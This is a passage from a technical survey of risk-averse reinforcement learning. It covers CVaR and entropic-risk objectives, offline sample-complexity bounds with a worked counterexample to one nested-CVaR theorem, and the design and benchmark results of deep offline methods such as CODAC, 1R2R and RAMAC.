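Muni and colleagues illustrate the difference on a path with rewards 1, −3 and 1, followed by zeros, with γ = 0.5 and a target of 0. The old construction assigns zero at every step. The new one assigns 0, −1 and 1. The initial gain is above the target, so it counts for nothing. The loss cancels that gain and creates a shortfall, and the third reward makes up part of it. An algorithm that learns from experience therefore gets an immediate signal at the step that did the harm.

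Progress towards a target cannot exceed the size of the return, so the absolute value of the new value function is at most r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The backup shrinks errors by the factor γ on all bounded functions, and its only fixed point among them is the correct value function. Budgets outside the range of possible returns behave like the nearest endpoint, so the continuous budget variable now has a finite range.

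It still needs a grid. Muni and colleagues round the budget consistently in one direction to get a lower bound on the best CVaR and in the other direction to get an upper bound. Their proof assumes that rewards are never positive, which costs little because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With grid spacing Δ, each bound is within

γΔ / ((1−γ)α)

of the best CVaR. The policy that comes with the lower bound is certain to achieve at least that bound. So the user gets an interval that contains the optimum and a policy whose true CVaR lies inside it, without knowing the optimum in advance.

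The number of budget levels needed rises as α falls. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an accuracy of 0.1 requires a spacing of 1/900, or about 18,000 budget levels for every state. At α = 0.01 it would require about 180,000. These are worst-case figures and the bound may well be pessimistic, but the small α used to study very rare disasters is still likely to require a large table.

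Muni and colleagues ran small experiments in which a robot crosses a grid, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. The robot sometimes moves in the wrong direction. They used 5,000 budget levels and ten random seeds, and tested each policy on 10,000 runs. For small α, their policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral one. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and eventually switched to a longer, safer route. Value iteration, which is given the dynamics, and Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, agreed closely except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. The upper and lower bounds also moved closer together as the grid of budget levels became finer.

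Because the budget follows a known rule, Q-learning can use one observed transition to compute what would have happened to the budget from every possible starting level. It then updates the extended states for all of those levels at once, so one transition yields thousands of updates. However, the convergence proof assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

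## Proved guarantees for risk-sensitive learning from fixed data

An offline learner cannot try every action infinitely often, so it must rely on penalties, as it does for average reward. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published penalised algorithms for static and nested risk that cover every OCE. Their static guarantee holds after small repairs, but the bound for CVaR at α = 0.05 requires 400 times as much data as the bound for the mean. Their nested guarantee is false for CVaR, as a two-state example shows. A month later, Bahrami and colleagues published a guarantee for nested entropic risk that avoids this error but requires strong data coverage.

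### The nested algorithm

Both algorithms of Wang and colleagues learn from K recorded episodes of H steps each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are deterministic but unknown. The nested algorithm differs from ordinary pessimistic value iteration in two ways: it replaces the average over next states with the OCE, and its penalty depends on the utility function u. It works backwards from the last step and computes

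Q̂ₕ(s,a) = r̂ₕ(s,a) + OCE(V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)) − Γₕ(s,a),

where r̂ₕ is the estimated reward and the next state s′ follows the estimated probabilities. It then clips the result to lie between 0 and H−h+1, the most that the remaining steps can pay, and picks the action with the highest value. To compute the OCE, it maximises a concave function of a single number b, which is easy.

The penalty is

Γₕ(s,a) = 1/√N + [u(H−h) − u(−(H−h))] · √(2 log(SAHK/δ)/N),

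where A is the number of actions and N counts the records of the pair (s,a) at step h, or is 1 if there are none. The term 1/√N allows for the unknown reward. A single record reveals a deterministic reward exactly, so this term only matters for pairs that the dataset lacks. The square bracket comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs the range of whatever the learner averages. Here the learner averages u(V̂ₕ₊₁ − b), and since both V̂ₕ₊₁ and b lie between 0 and H−h, the argument of u lies between −(H−h) and H−h.

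For CVaR the bracket equals (H−h)/α. Suppose the van's owner has ten million recorded episodes of eleven months each, and wants the penalty for the first month to be below 1 when δ = 0.05. With α = 0.05, the owner needs about 1.9 million records of the state and action in question, compared with about 19,000 for the mean under the same formula. This ratio of 100 understates the difference, because the formula's bracket for the mean is twice as wide as necessary. With the tightest bracket in both cases, the ratio would be 1/α² = 400.

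Wang and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1−δ, the suboptimality of the learned policy under the nested objective is at most

Σₕ [1 + u(H−h) − u(−(H−h))] · √(C*S/K),

up to constants and logarithms. This is their Theorem 6. If L is the steepest slope of u between −H and H, the bracket is at most 1 + 2(H−h)L. The slope L is 1 for the mean, 1/α for CVaR, e^(θH) for entropic risk and 1 + 2cH for mean minus c times the variance. With u(t) = t, the bound reduces to H²·√(C*S/K), which is the Hoeffding rate for average reward.

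### The static algorithm

The static algorithm adds the remaining budget b to the state. After the last step, the value of a state with budget b is u(−b). The backup is

Q̂ₕ(s,b,a) = Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′, b − r̂ₕ(s,a)) − 2HL · √(2 log(SAHK/δ)/N).

The algorithm clips this value between u(−b), the score if the agent receives no more reward, and u(H−h+1−b), the score if every remaining step gives reward 1. It then chooses the initial target b that maximises b + V̂₁(s₁,b), where s₁ is the initial state.

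The penalty is the same for every budget. Since the budget follows a known rule, the dataset doesn't have to cover the budget levels separately.

Wang and colleagues bound the suboptimality of the static policy by

H²L · √(C*S/K) + (1 + L)ς,

again up to constants and logarithms in the first term. Here ς is the spacing of the budget grid. With α = 0.05 and a spacing of 0.01, the grid adds 0.21 to the bound, so a small α calls for a finer grid as well as more data.

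The proof of this theorem needs two small corrections, neither of which changes the conclusion. First, it counts one action per state, but the best static policy can take different actions in the same state at different budgets, as it did in the choice between the sure 3 and the gamble. S should therefore be replaced by the number of state-action pairs that the best policy uses, which is at most S·A. Second, the grid term covers only the rounding of the initial budget, but later budgets also fall between grid points if the rewards are not multiples of ς. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) handles this in the online problem by rounding the rewards up to a grid of spacing η, which introduces an error of at most Hη/α in CVaR.

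Random rewards require a further change, because subtracting the average reward from the budget would be wrong. A reward that is 0 or 1 with equal chance leaves a different distribution of budgets from a reward that is always 0.5. Wang and colleagues give an extension that estimates the next state and the reward jointly.

### The price of a small α

The slope L multiplies the statistical part of the static bound, so at α = 0.05 this part is 20 times as large as for the mean. Because it shrinks as 1/√K, reducing it to the size it has for the mean takes 400 times as many episodes. We would like to know whether risk-averse learning really needs that many more episodes or whether the analysis is loose.

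The lower bound that Wang and colleagues prove does not help, because for CVaR it is almost always zero. Their Theorem 8 states that every method, static or nested, has a suboptimality on some problem of at least a constant times

[u(ρH − b*) − u(−b*)] · √(C*SH/K),

where ρ is a fraction between 0 and 1 and b* maximises b + u(ρH − b)/(2H) + (1 − 1/(2H))·u(−b) over b between 0 and ρH. For CVaR, u is zero for positive arguments and −b/α at −b, so b* maximises b·[1 − (1 − 1/(2H))/α]. When α is below 1 − 1/(2H), the bracket is negative and the best b is 0. The factor in front of the square root is then u(ρH) − u(0) = 0. With H = 20, this happens for every α below 0.975.

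The hard problems in the proof show why. In them, an action leads to a good state with a probability of about 1/(2H), and the learner has to find the action that makes this slightly more likely. CVaR ignores the best outcomes. If a success occurs in only one case out of forty, the worst 5% of cases contain no successes whichever action the agent takes, so a bad choice does not lower CVaR. Bahrami and colleagues also found this lower bound hard to interpret because it depends on an optimiser and a free parameter.

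Wang, Kallus and Sun used a better construction for CVaR, in which failures are rare. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and another does so with probability 0.96, and both give 0 otherwise. At α = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0, because failures make up all of the worst 5% of outcomes, while the second has a CVaR of 0.2, because failures make up only four fifths of them. A difference of one percentage point in the success rate therefore changes the objective by 0.2. In general, to detect a difference of Δ in CVaR, a learner has to detect a difference of αΔ in a failure rate close to α, which takes on the order of 1/(αΔ²) trials.

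Wang, Kallus and Sun applied this argument to live interaction, where it gives a minimum regret proportional to √(SAK/α) when total returns lie between 0 and 1. The calculation for the two actions is the same if the trials come from a fixed dataset, so at α = 0.05 static CVaR needs at least about 20 times as much data as the mean. The amount of data it needs therefore lies somewhere between 1/α and 1/α² times what the mean requires.

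The online results suggest that 1/α may be achievable. The shortfall below the α-quantile is zero in all but a fraction α of cases, so its variance is at most α when returns lie between 0 and 1. A Bernstein penalty scales with the standard deviation, which is at most √α, while a Hoeffding penalty scales with the full range. Dividing by α then gives 1/√α instead of 1/α. For bandits, Wang, Kallus and Sun proved that this works for all reward distributions. For problems with many steps, their regret bound is √(SAK)/α in general and improves to √(SAK/α) only if the returns of every policy have a continuous distribution with a density bounded away from zero. The variance is small only if the learner sets its target near the true quantile, which it may not be able to find without this density condition. It is not known whether the condition is necessary. Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding penalties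 throughout, so an offline version with Bernstein penalties seems the obvious next step.

### Features instead of a table

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless when nearly every state in the dataset is new. Wang and colleagues therefore extend both algorithms to linear decision processes, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features φ(s,a). The static version fits one regression at each step and budget to predict the next value from the features. The nested version needs separate regressions for the reward and for the utility u(V̂ₕ₊₁ − b) at each b.

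In place of 1/√N, the penalty uses √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records. This quantity is small if the dataset contains many records with similar features. If each state-action pair has a feature of its own, it equals 1/√(N+1), so it generalises the count. The static suboptimality is then at most of order

d·H·L · Σₕ E[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] + (1 + L)ς,

where the expectation follows the best policy. Neither S nor C* appears, because the expectation already measures how well the data cover the best policy's path. The regression error for a single value function fixed in advance grows only as √d. But the value estimates depend on the same records as the regressions, so the proof has to control the error for every value function that the algorithm could have produced, and this raises √d to d.

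A tabular problem is a linear problem with d = S·A features, and when both results apply, the linear bound is larger than the tabular one by a factor of about S·A. Random rewards also raise the number of features from d to d², because the next state and reward need a joint model.

The slope has a similar effect for static risk measures, with even more general models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, bound online regret by the product of a learning term that does not depend on risk and a constant for the risk measure. The constant is H/α for CVaR and (e^(θH) − 1)/θ for entropic risk.

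### Two states that refute the nested bound

Suppose an episode has 20 steps and starts in a bad state, which gives no reward during the first 19 steps. After each of these steps, the agent stays there with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to a good state, where it remains and receives a reward of 1 per step. If the agent is still in the bad state at step 20, it has to choose between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the learner does not know which. No other choice has any effect.

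Under nested CVaR with α = 0.1, the worst 10% of next states at step 19 is exactly the bad state, so the value of the bad state at step 19 equals its value at step 20. The same holds at every earlier step. The value of a policy is therefore 1 if it takes the right action at step 20 and 0 if it takes the wrong one.

An episode reaches this choice with probability 10⁻¹⁹, so the chance that any episode in a dataset of 10¹² reaches it is one in ten million. If none does, the dataset is equally likely whichever action is rewarded, so it can't help the learner choose. A learner that always picks the first action loses 1 when the second is rewarded, and a learner that picks each with probability 1/2 loses 1/2 whichever is rewarded.

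Theorem 6 nevertheless implies a small loss. If the behaviour policy takes both actions equally often, the best policy takes the right one at most twice as often as the dataset does, so C* = 2. With S = 2, √(C*S/K) is two millionths, and the sum multiplying it is 1,920. Including the constants and logarithms from the proof, the bound is about 0.07 with 99% confidence. The true loss is at least 1/2 in one of the two versions, so the theorem is false for CVaR.

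Larger constants would not make the bound hold, because with 40 steps instead of 20, the sum in front of the square root grows about fourfold while the probability of reaching the choice falls to 10⁻³⁹. The example also satisfies the theorem's assumptions, which are that the data come from a behaviour policy in the same environment and that the slope of u is finite.

### Errors follow the reweighted law

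The mistake is in the step that carries the gap between the best value and the pessimistic estimate from one time step back to the previous one. For average reward, the gap at step h is at most the average gap at step h+1 plus twice the penalty. Wang and colleagues' Lemma 15 asserts that the same ordinary average works for an OCE:

OCE(V*) − OCE(V̂) ≤ E[V* − V̂].

In the example, suppose the true best value of the bad state at step 20 is 1 and its estimate is 0, while the value of the good state is correct. The CVaR of the next value is 1 under the true values and 0 under the estimates, so the left-hand side is 1. The bad state has probability 0.1, so the right-hand side is 0.1. Over 19 steps, the lemma would reduce a gap of 1 to 10⁻¹⁹, but the real gap stays at 1.

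Wang and colleagues need the slope of u to be at most 1 to derive the inequality, but the slope for CVaR is 1/α below the target. The mean is the only OCE that meets this condition. Since u is concave with slope 1 at zero, its slope at negative arguments is at least 1. If it is also at most 1, then u(t) = t for all negative t, and the OCE reduces to the mean. The proof as written therefore covers only average reward. The theorem for nested risk with linear features has the same defect because it relies on the same lemma.

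The dual formula for CVaR gives a correct version of the inequality. Let ξ be the worst-case weights for the estimated values V̂. Then CVaR(V̂) = E[ξV̂], and CVaR(V*) is at most E[ξV*] because the true worst case could only be lower. Subtracting gives

CVaR(V*) − CVaR(V̂) ≤ E[ξ(V* − V̂)].

The gap is therefore an average under the reweighted law, the distribution of states that results when the adversary makes bad outcomes up to 1/α times as likely at each step. Applying this at every step bounds the suboptimality by the sum of the penalties along a path where the agent takes the best policy's actions and the adversary reweights the transitions. Here the adversary keeps the agent in the bad state throughout, so the penalty at step 20 counts in full.

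Wang and colleagues do use a reweighted distribution elsewhere in the proof, to show that the pessimistic estimate is a valid lower bound. The errors in that step all have a favourable sign, so it doesn't matter how often they occur. Their frequency matters only for the loss caused by pessimism, for which Wang and colleagues return to the ordinary distribution.

The corrected inequality changes the theorem's coverage coefficient to the largest ratio between visits under the reweighted law and visits in the dataset. This coefficient can be (1/α)^(H−1) times C*, as in the example, where C* is 2 and the corrected coefficient is 2 × 10¹⁹. The number of episodes needed can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the dataset covers the best policy almost perfectly in the usual sense.

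Online learning has the same difficulty. No action in the example makes the bad state more likely to persist, so an online learner would also need about 10¹⁹ episodes. This is why α^(H−1) appears in Du and co-authors' 2022 regret analysis of online learning with nested CVaR. A simulator that can start from any state would solve the problem by letting the learner immediately try both actions in the bad state at step 20.

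The static algorithm's bound contains the factor 1/α once instead of once per step. With the budget in the state, its backup is an ordinary average, so errors add up along the best policy's true path, as they do for average reward. Risk enters only through the values at the end of the episode, whose range is up to H/α.

On the two-state example, the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 17.9, the average return of the 10% of episodes that are still in the bad state at step 2. The unknown choice at step 20 changes this by at most 10⁻¹⁸, so an owner who cares about the worst tenth of all episodes can ignore it. Under the nested objective, the same choice determines the value, so one drawback of nested CVaR is that it depends on events that no realistic dataset contains.

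### Entropic risk and its exponential price

Bahrami and colleagues study nested entropic risk in the discounted problem with no final step. Their algorithm is the usual pessimistic value iteration with −(1/θ) log E[e^(−θV)] in place of the average, though they write β for θ. The algorithm also handles negative θ, which describes a risk-seeking agent, but the formulas below are for positive θ.

Write x = θ/(1−γ), which is θ times the largest possible value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the penalty is

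(1/θ) · [√((eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2)/N(s,a)) + (eˣ − 1)/N(s,a)],

with a cap of 1/(1−γ), which also applies to pairs without records. Bahrami and colleagues prove that, for small ε, the learned policy is within ε of the best if the number of records is at least of order

S·C / (d*min·(1−γ)²·ε²) · (eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2)/θ²,

where C is the clipped coverage coefficient and d*min is the share of time that the best policy spends in the state it visits least. They also prove that no method can succeed on all problems with fewer records than order

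S·C / ((1−γ)·ε²) · (eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2)/θ².

The last factor appears in both bounds and contains the effect of risk. As θ approaches 0, it approaches 1/(1−γ)², and the lower bound becomes the familiar S·C/((1−γ)³ε²) for average reward. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 1.09 times this limit, so mild caution barely raises either bound. The ratio grows to about 220 at θ = 1 and more than a million at θ = 2.

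The reason is that entropic risk gives very rare disasters a large weight. Suppose the next state is worth 0 with probability 1/22,000 and 10 otherwise. The chance of a zero lowers the average by less than 0.0005, but at θ = 1 it lowers the entropic value from 10 to about 9.3. A learner that has to be accurate to within 0.5 therefore needs enough records to notice an event that happens once in about e¹⁰ (roughly 22,000) times.

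In a problem with eight states, C = 10, γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the lower bound shows that 1.1 million records are too few to guarantee an accuracy of 0.0035. The upper bound guarantees this accuracy only with more than 10¹⁸ records, not counting logarithmic factors, even if the best policy visits all eight states equally often. Much of this difference comes from loose constants, as it did for average reward.

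Wang and colleagues also report an exponential factor in their lower bound, but they obtain it with the utility (e^(θt) − 1)/θ. This function is convex, so it describes a risk-seeking agent, and their definition of an OCE requires a concave one. With the risk-averse utility, the factor in their bound is never much more than 1/θ. The evidence that an exponential factor is unavoidable for risk-averse offline learners therefore comes from Bahrami and colleagues.

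Bernstein penalties matter here, as they did for static CVaR. For entropic risk, the static bound of Wang and colleagues has a slope of e^(θH), so the number of episodes needed scales as e^(2θH). Bahrami and colleagues compare their result with robust fitted-Z iteration, an earlier method for nested entropic risk whose bound also has twice the exponent of theirs. At θ = 1 and an effective horizon of 10, halving the exponent reduces the bound by a factor of about 22,000.

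Zhang and co-authors had already given pessimistic algorithms with proved guarantees for static entropic risk in linear problems in 2024. Bahrami and colleagues describe these as applying to the total reward of an episode with a fixed number of steps. Without discounting, nested and static entropic risk are the same, so a static guarantee is also a nested one. The static algorithm of Wang and colleagues therefore has a valid nested guarantee for undiscounted entropic risk, although their nested theorem has no valid proof.

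### What remains of the coverage problem

The upper and lower bounds of Bahrami and colleagues differ by a factor of 1/((1−γ)·d*min), where d*min is the smallest share of the best policy's visits that goes to any state. The 1/d*min part can be very large. The shares of the S states add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/S, and the upper bound therefore grows at least with the square of the number of states. If the best policy never visits some state, d*min is zero and the upper bound guarantees nothing, even though that state may not affect the result.

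This factor comes from the way the proof avoids the error in Lemma 15. Bahrami and colleagues bound the largest gap over all states instead of following the gap along a path. This limits the gap under any distribution of states, including the reweighted one, but it requires the penalty to be small in every state under the best policy's action. They then bound the largest penalty by the average penalty along the best policy's path, divided by d*min.

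Both 1/d*min and, for CVaR, (1/α)^(H−1) limit the factor by which reweighting can increase the visits to a state. The first limit holds because a state's share of the reweighted visits is at most 1. The second holds because an adversary can multiply a probability by at most 1/α per step. Both equal 10¹⁹ for the bad state at step 20 of the example, so neither can be removed for nested CVaR without another assumption.

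Entropic risk may be less sensitive to rare states. Without discounting, the weights along a path multiply to e^(−θ × return), divided by its average over paths. With returns between 0 and H, no path can become more than e^(θH) times as likely, however rare its states are. At θ = 1 and H = 10, this limit is about 22,000, which is large but far below 10¹⁹. With discounting, the weights no longer multiply to exactly this expression, and Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on d*min can be removed.

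## Deep-learning methods that optimise tail outcomes from fixed data

The proved guarantees for risk-averse offline learning require a tabular problem or features chosen in advance. Practical systems for problems such as controlling a walking robot use neural networks. Since 2021, several groups have trained networks to optimise CVaR from fixed datasets. Their methods often improve the worst outcomes in simulation, but none has a suboptimality bound. Their theorems cover only finite tables, single decisions or idealised losses.

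### Learning quantiles from single transitions

The direct way to optimise CVaR is to run the current policy many times and adjust it using only the worst episodes. Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that this discards a fraction 1−α of the episodes, or 90% at α = 0.1. An offline learner can't run the policy, so it has to estimate the distribution of the total return from individual recorded transitions. A distributional critic is a network that does this.

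A distributional critic replaces the ordinary critic's Q-value with Z(s,a;τ), an estimate of the τ-quantile of the return after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. It learns by quantile regression. For τ = 0.1, a sampled return above the estimate moves the estimate up by 0.1 of a step, and a return below it moves the estimate down by 0.9 of a step. These movements balance when the estimate is at the 0.1-quantile, with one return in ten below it.

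The dataset contains no complete returns of the current policy, so the critic builds its samples from one record at a time:

r + γZ(s′,a′;τ′),

where s′ is the recorded next state, a′ is the action that the current policy would take there, and τ′ ranges over the quantile levels. This is the usual backup, except that it passes back a whole distribution instead of a mean. With exact distributions and known probabilities, the only solution is the true distribution of the policy's return. With a network and a fixed dataset, a′ may be an action that nobody recorded, and the critic then learns from its own guess.

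CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. In a toy problem from *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026), actions on an outer ring give a reward of about 9 but incur a penalty of 40 with probability 0.05, while actions in the centre give about 5. The ring has the higher mean, 7, but the worst tenth of its outcomes is half −31 and half 9, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −11, compared with 5 for the centre.

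A critic with 20 evenly spaced quantiles would average the lowest two, −31 and 9, and get −11. With 32 quantiles, the default in RAMAC, it would average the lowest three, which are −31, −31 and 9, and get −17.7. This error comes from the spacing of the quantiles, so more data would not remove it. The low quantiles are also the hardest to learn, because few records include rare outcomes.

### Choosing by CVaR in every state

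Most offline methods for tail outcomes have the policy choose, in each state, the action with the highest CVaR according to the critic. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, warn that the resulting policy may optimise neither static nor nested CVaR, an observation they credit to Lim and Malik (2022).

The backup itself applies no risk measure, so the critic's CVaR in a state is the static CVaR of the future return and ignores rewards the agent has already collected. In the earlier example, the agent received 0 or 4 and then chose between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 10. At α = 1/2 the gamble alone has a CVaR of 0, so this rule always takes the sure 3 and achieves a static CVaR of 3 instead of the possible 3.5.

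The rule can also miss the nested optimum. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 1 and the two coin tosses that pay 10, 6, 4 or 0. The critic gives the tosses a CVaR of 2, the average of 4 and 0, so the agent chooses them. But their nested CVaR is 0, so the sure 1 is better under the nested objective.

### O-RAAC and CODAC

Both of the first two offline methods, from 2021, choose actions by the critic's CVaR, and they differ in how they deal with actions that the dataset lacks. Núria Armengol Urpí, Sebastian Curi and Andreas Krause proposed O-RAAC, the offline risk-averse actor-critic. (An actor is a network that chooses actions, and the critic supplies the values for training it.) O-RAAC first trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each state it draws an action b from this model, and a second network adds a correction that raises CVaR:

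a = b + ζ(s,b), with the size of ζ at most Φ.

If Φ is 0, the policy is pure imitation. A larger Φ lets the policy improve more but also move further from the dataset.

CODAC (conservative offline distributional actor-critic), by Yecheng Ma, Dinesh Jayaraman and Osbert Bastani, instead leaves the actor unconstrained and adds a penalty to the critic's loss. The penalty lowers the estimated return quantiles of actions missing from the dataset relative to those of recorded actions, so the actor is less likely to choose the missing ones.

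Ma and co-authors proved that CODAC's estimated quantiles converge to lower bounds on the true quantiles of the policy's return, at every level simultaneously, if the decision process is finite and the penalty is large enough. Since CVaR and the mean are averages of quantiles, the estimates of both are lower bounds as well. This is the weakest of the guarantees set out at the start, and the proof covers only the tabular case. A neural critic uses the same penalty, but its quantiles are not guaranteed to stay below the true ones.

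### 1R2R: one risk measure over an ensemble of models

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) proposed dropping the separate protection against missing data. Its algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and reward. The networks' predictions differ more where the dataset has few similar records, so predictions drawn from the whole ensemble vary widely there even if the environment is deterministic. A risk measure penalises this variation, so it penalises missing data as well as randomness in the environment.

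The algorithm generates short synthetic episodes that start from recorded states. At each step it

1. lets the current policy choose an action,
2. draws several candidate next states from the ensemble,
3. ranks them by their current estimated value,
4. moves probability to the worst ones, as in the dual formula for CVaR, and
5. draws the next state from these new probabilities.

With ten candidates and α = 0.5, the next state is one of the worst five. A standard actor-critic method then learns from a mixture of synthetic and real records. The objective is nested CVaR in the averaged model, but the algorithm optimises it only approximately because the real records are unmodified.

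Rigter and colleagues prove a formula for one step in one dimension. Suppose each network predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_A, the networks' means are themselves Gaussian with standard deviation σ_E, and the value changes linearly with the next state, with slope K. Then at α = 0.1 the CVaR of the next state's value is its mean minus

1.755 · |K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

Here σ_A is aleatoric uncertainty and σ_E is epistemic uncertainty, and each lowers the value. The formula does not bound the policy's loss in the real environment.

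The experiments measured static CVaR at α = 0.1 over five random seeds. In one task, the agent converts a sum of money before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates, and the dataset comes from a random policy. In another, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effect varies from step to step. The scores below run roughly from 0 to 100.

| Method | Currency, mean | Currency, CVaR | HIV, mean | HIV, CVaR |
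|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| 1R2R without the risk measure | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| O-RAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| RAMBO (risk-neutral, uses a model) | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| TD3+BC (risk-neutral, imitates the data) | 100.4 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 35.8 |

In the currency task, the risk measure doubles the tail score and lowers the mean by about a fifth. CODAC's tail score is slightly higher. O-RAAC scores zero, perhaps because it has to stay close to random actions. In the HIV task, the risk-neutral RAMBO comes within 1.4 points of 1R2R's tail score, so most of 1R2R's lead over the other methods there may not come from its handling of risk.

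Rigter and colleagues also tested 1R2R on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2D, that were pushed at random. 1R2R had a better tail score than O-RAAC on all twelve datasets and than CODAC on nine. It did badly where the data mixed two policies of different quality. On the noisier Walker2D task with such data, it scored 10.8, while TD3+BC, which does not account for risk, scored 60.2.

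1R2R's risk parameter and the length of its synthetic episodes were chosen by testing policies in the environment. An offline learner can't do that, so the scores somewhat overstate what the method would achieve from the data alone. This tuning also partly makes up for the mismatch between the nested objective used in training and the static one used in the tests.

### RAMAC: imitation and CVaR in one loss

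RAMAC is designed for datasets that mix several policies. A simple actor, which outputs an average action plus noise, represents such data poorly because the average of two good actions may be a bad one. RAMAC uses a generative actor instead. In the main version, RADAC, this is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in five denoising steps and can represent several separate clusters of actions in the same state.

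Its critic is the quantile critic described above, or rather two of them, with training targets taken from the lower one to curb overestimation. The actor minimises

imitation loss − η · (average CVaR of its actions).

The imitation loss measures how poorly the diffusion model reconstructs recorded actions. The CVaR of each action comes from the critic's lowest quantiles, and its gradient passes back through all five denoising steps. In the toy problem, the actor first learns to reproduce both the ring and the centre. As the critic's estimates begin to reflect the ring's rare penalty, the actor shifts probability to the centre.

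Fukazawa and colleagues contrast this with O-RAAC, whose corrections can push an action off the ring and into the empty gap beside it. In their first lemma, they show that if such a policy has probability density of at least c on a region outside the data, it chooses actions there with probability at least c times the region's size. The lemma does little more than restate its assumption, and it gives no conditions under which the assumption holds.

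The second, more informative lemma bounds the probability that the learned policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes. In a given state, this probability is at most 1 − e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy to the learned policy. D measures how poorly the learned policy predicts recorded actions, and is zero when the two policies agree. A divergence of 0.1 limits the probability to 9.5%.

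The third result concerns a score that depends only on the action and lies between m and M. The CVaR of this score under the learned policy differs from its CVaR under the behaviour policy by at most

((M − m)/α) · √(D/2).

At α = 0.1, this bound equals the whole range of the score once D reaches 0.02, so it is informative only when the two policies are almost identical. It also applies to one state at a time and accounts only for randomness in the choice of action, not in the environment. Staying close to the behaviour policy's CVaR is also of little use if that CVaR is poor.

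Both divergence results require control of D itself, but training the diffusion model minimises a denoising loss as a substitute. Fukazawa and colleagues describe the results as formalising an idealised mechanism and say they have no finite-sample guarantee for neural networks or for datasets with partial coverage.

The RADAC experiments used three robots, Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, with rare penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. HalfCheetah, for example, loses 70 points with probability 0.05 at each step above a speed limit. The "medium-expert" datasets mix data from a mediocre policy and an expert one, and the "medium-replay" datasets contain all the data collected while training the mediocre policy. All methods trained on the penalised rewards. The table gives mean return and CVaR at α = 0.1 over five seeds, with ten test episodes per seed, so each CVaR score depends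 on about five episodes. FQL is a risk-neutral method with a generative actor.

| Dataset | RADAC, mean / CVaR | FQL, mean / CVaR | O-RAAC, mean / CVaR | CODAC, mean / CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 917 / 805 | 844 / 754 | 796 / 743 | 0 / 0 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 1709 / 573 | 1309 / 468 | 970 / 359 | 24 / −44 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1278 / 801 | 341 / −9 | 714 / 375 | 27 / −151 |
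| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 526 / 279 | 434 / 225 | 19 / −34 | 0 / −1 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 616 / 145 | 411 / 5 | 127 / −204 | 34 / −53 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 386 / −8 | 373 / −62 | −18 / −129 | −48 / −160 |

In the first evaluation, RADAC had the best mean and the best tail on all six datasets. A second evaluation used longer episodes and a fixed checkpoint, which prevented choosing the best point in each training run. There RADAC had the best tail on only two of the six datasets, the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Walker2D medium-replay it came sixth of seven with −310, while RAFMAC, a version of RAMAC with a different generative model, scored 8. On Walker2D medium-expert, RADAC scored 323 with a standard error of 757, so the ranking there means very little.

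CODAC's scores should also be read with caution. On Walker2D without penalties or pushes, Rigter and colleagues obtained a normalised mean of 112 for it from medium-expert data, one of the best results in their comparison. Its collapse here may come from the rare penalties, but it may also come from the settings, which its designers had tuned for the standard tasks and Fukazawa and colleagues did not retune.

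A smaller experiment, with three seeds, tested the generative imitation and CVaR terms of the loss separately. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, imitation alone gave a mean of 486 and a CVaR of 270, both higher than any competing method's in the main comparison. The full method gave 519 and 341. On Walker2D medium-replay, imitation alone had a slightly higher mean than the full method, 617 against 586, but a CVaR of −96 against 128. The CVaR term alone gave means of 3 on HalfCheetah and −14 on Walker2D, where 63% of the actions were far from any recorded in similar states. Imitation therefore accounts for most of the return, and adding the CVaR term improves the tail, moderately on HalfCheetah and by a lot on Walker2D.

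### Static risk with a neural critic

RAMAC still chooses actions by the CVaR of the future return alone. Moghimi and Ku avoid this by giving the network the rewards collected so far and the current discount factor. Their objective is a static spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the return's quantiles in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. CVaR gives weight 1/α to quantiles below α and none to the rest. In their main experiments, they use ω times the mean plus (1−ω) times CVaR, so that good outcomes still affect the objective.

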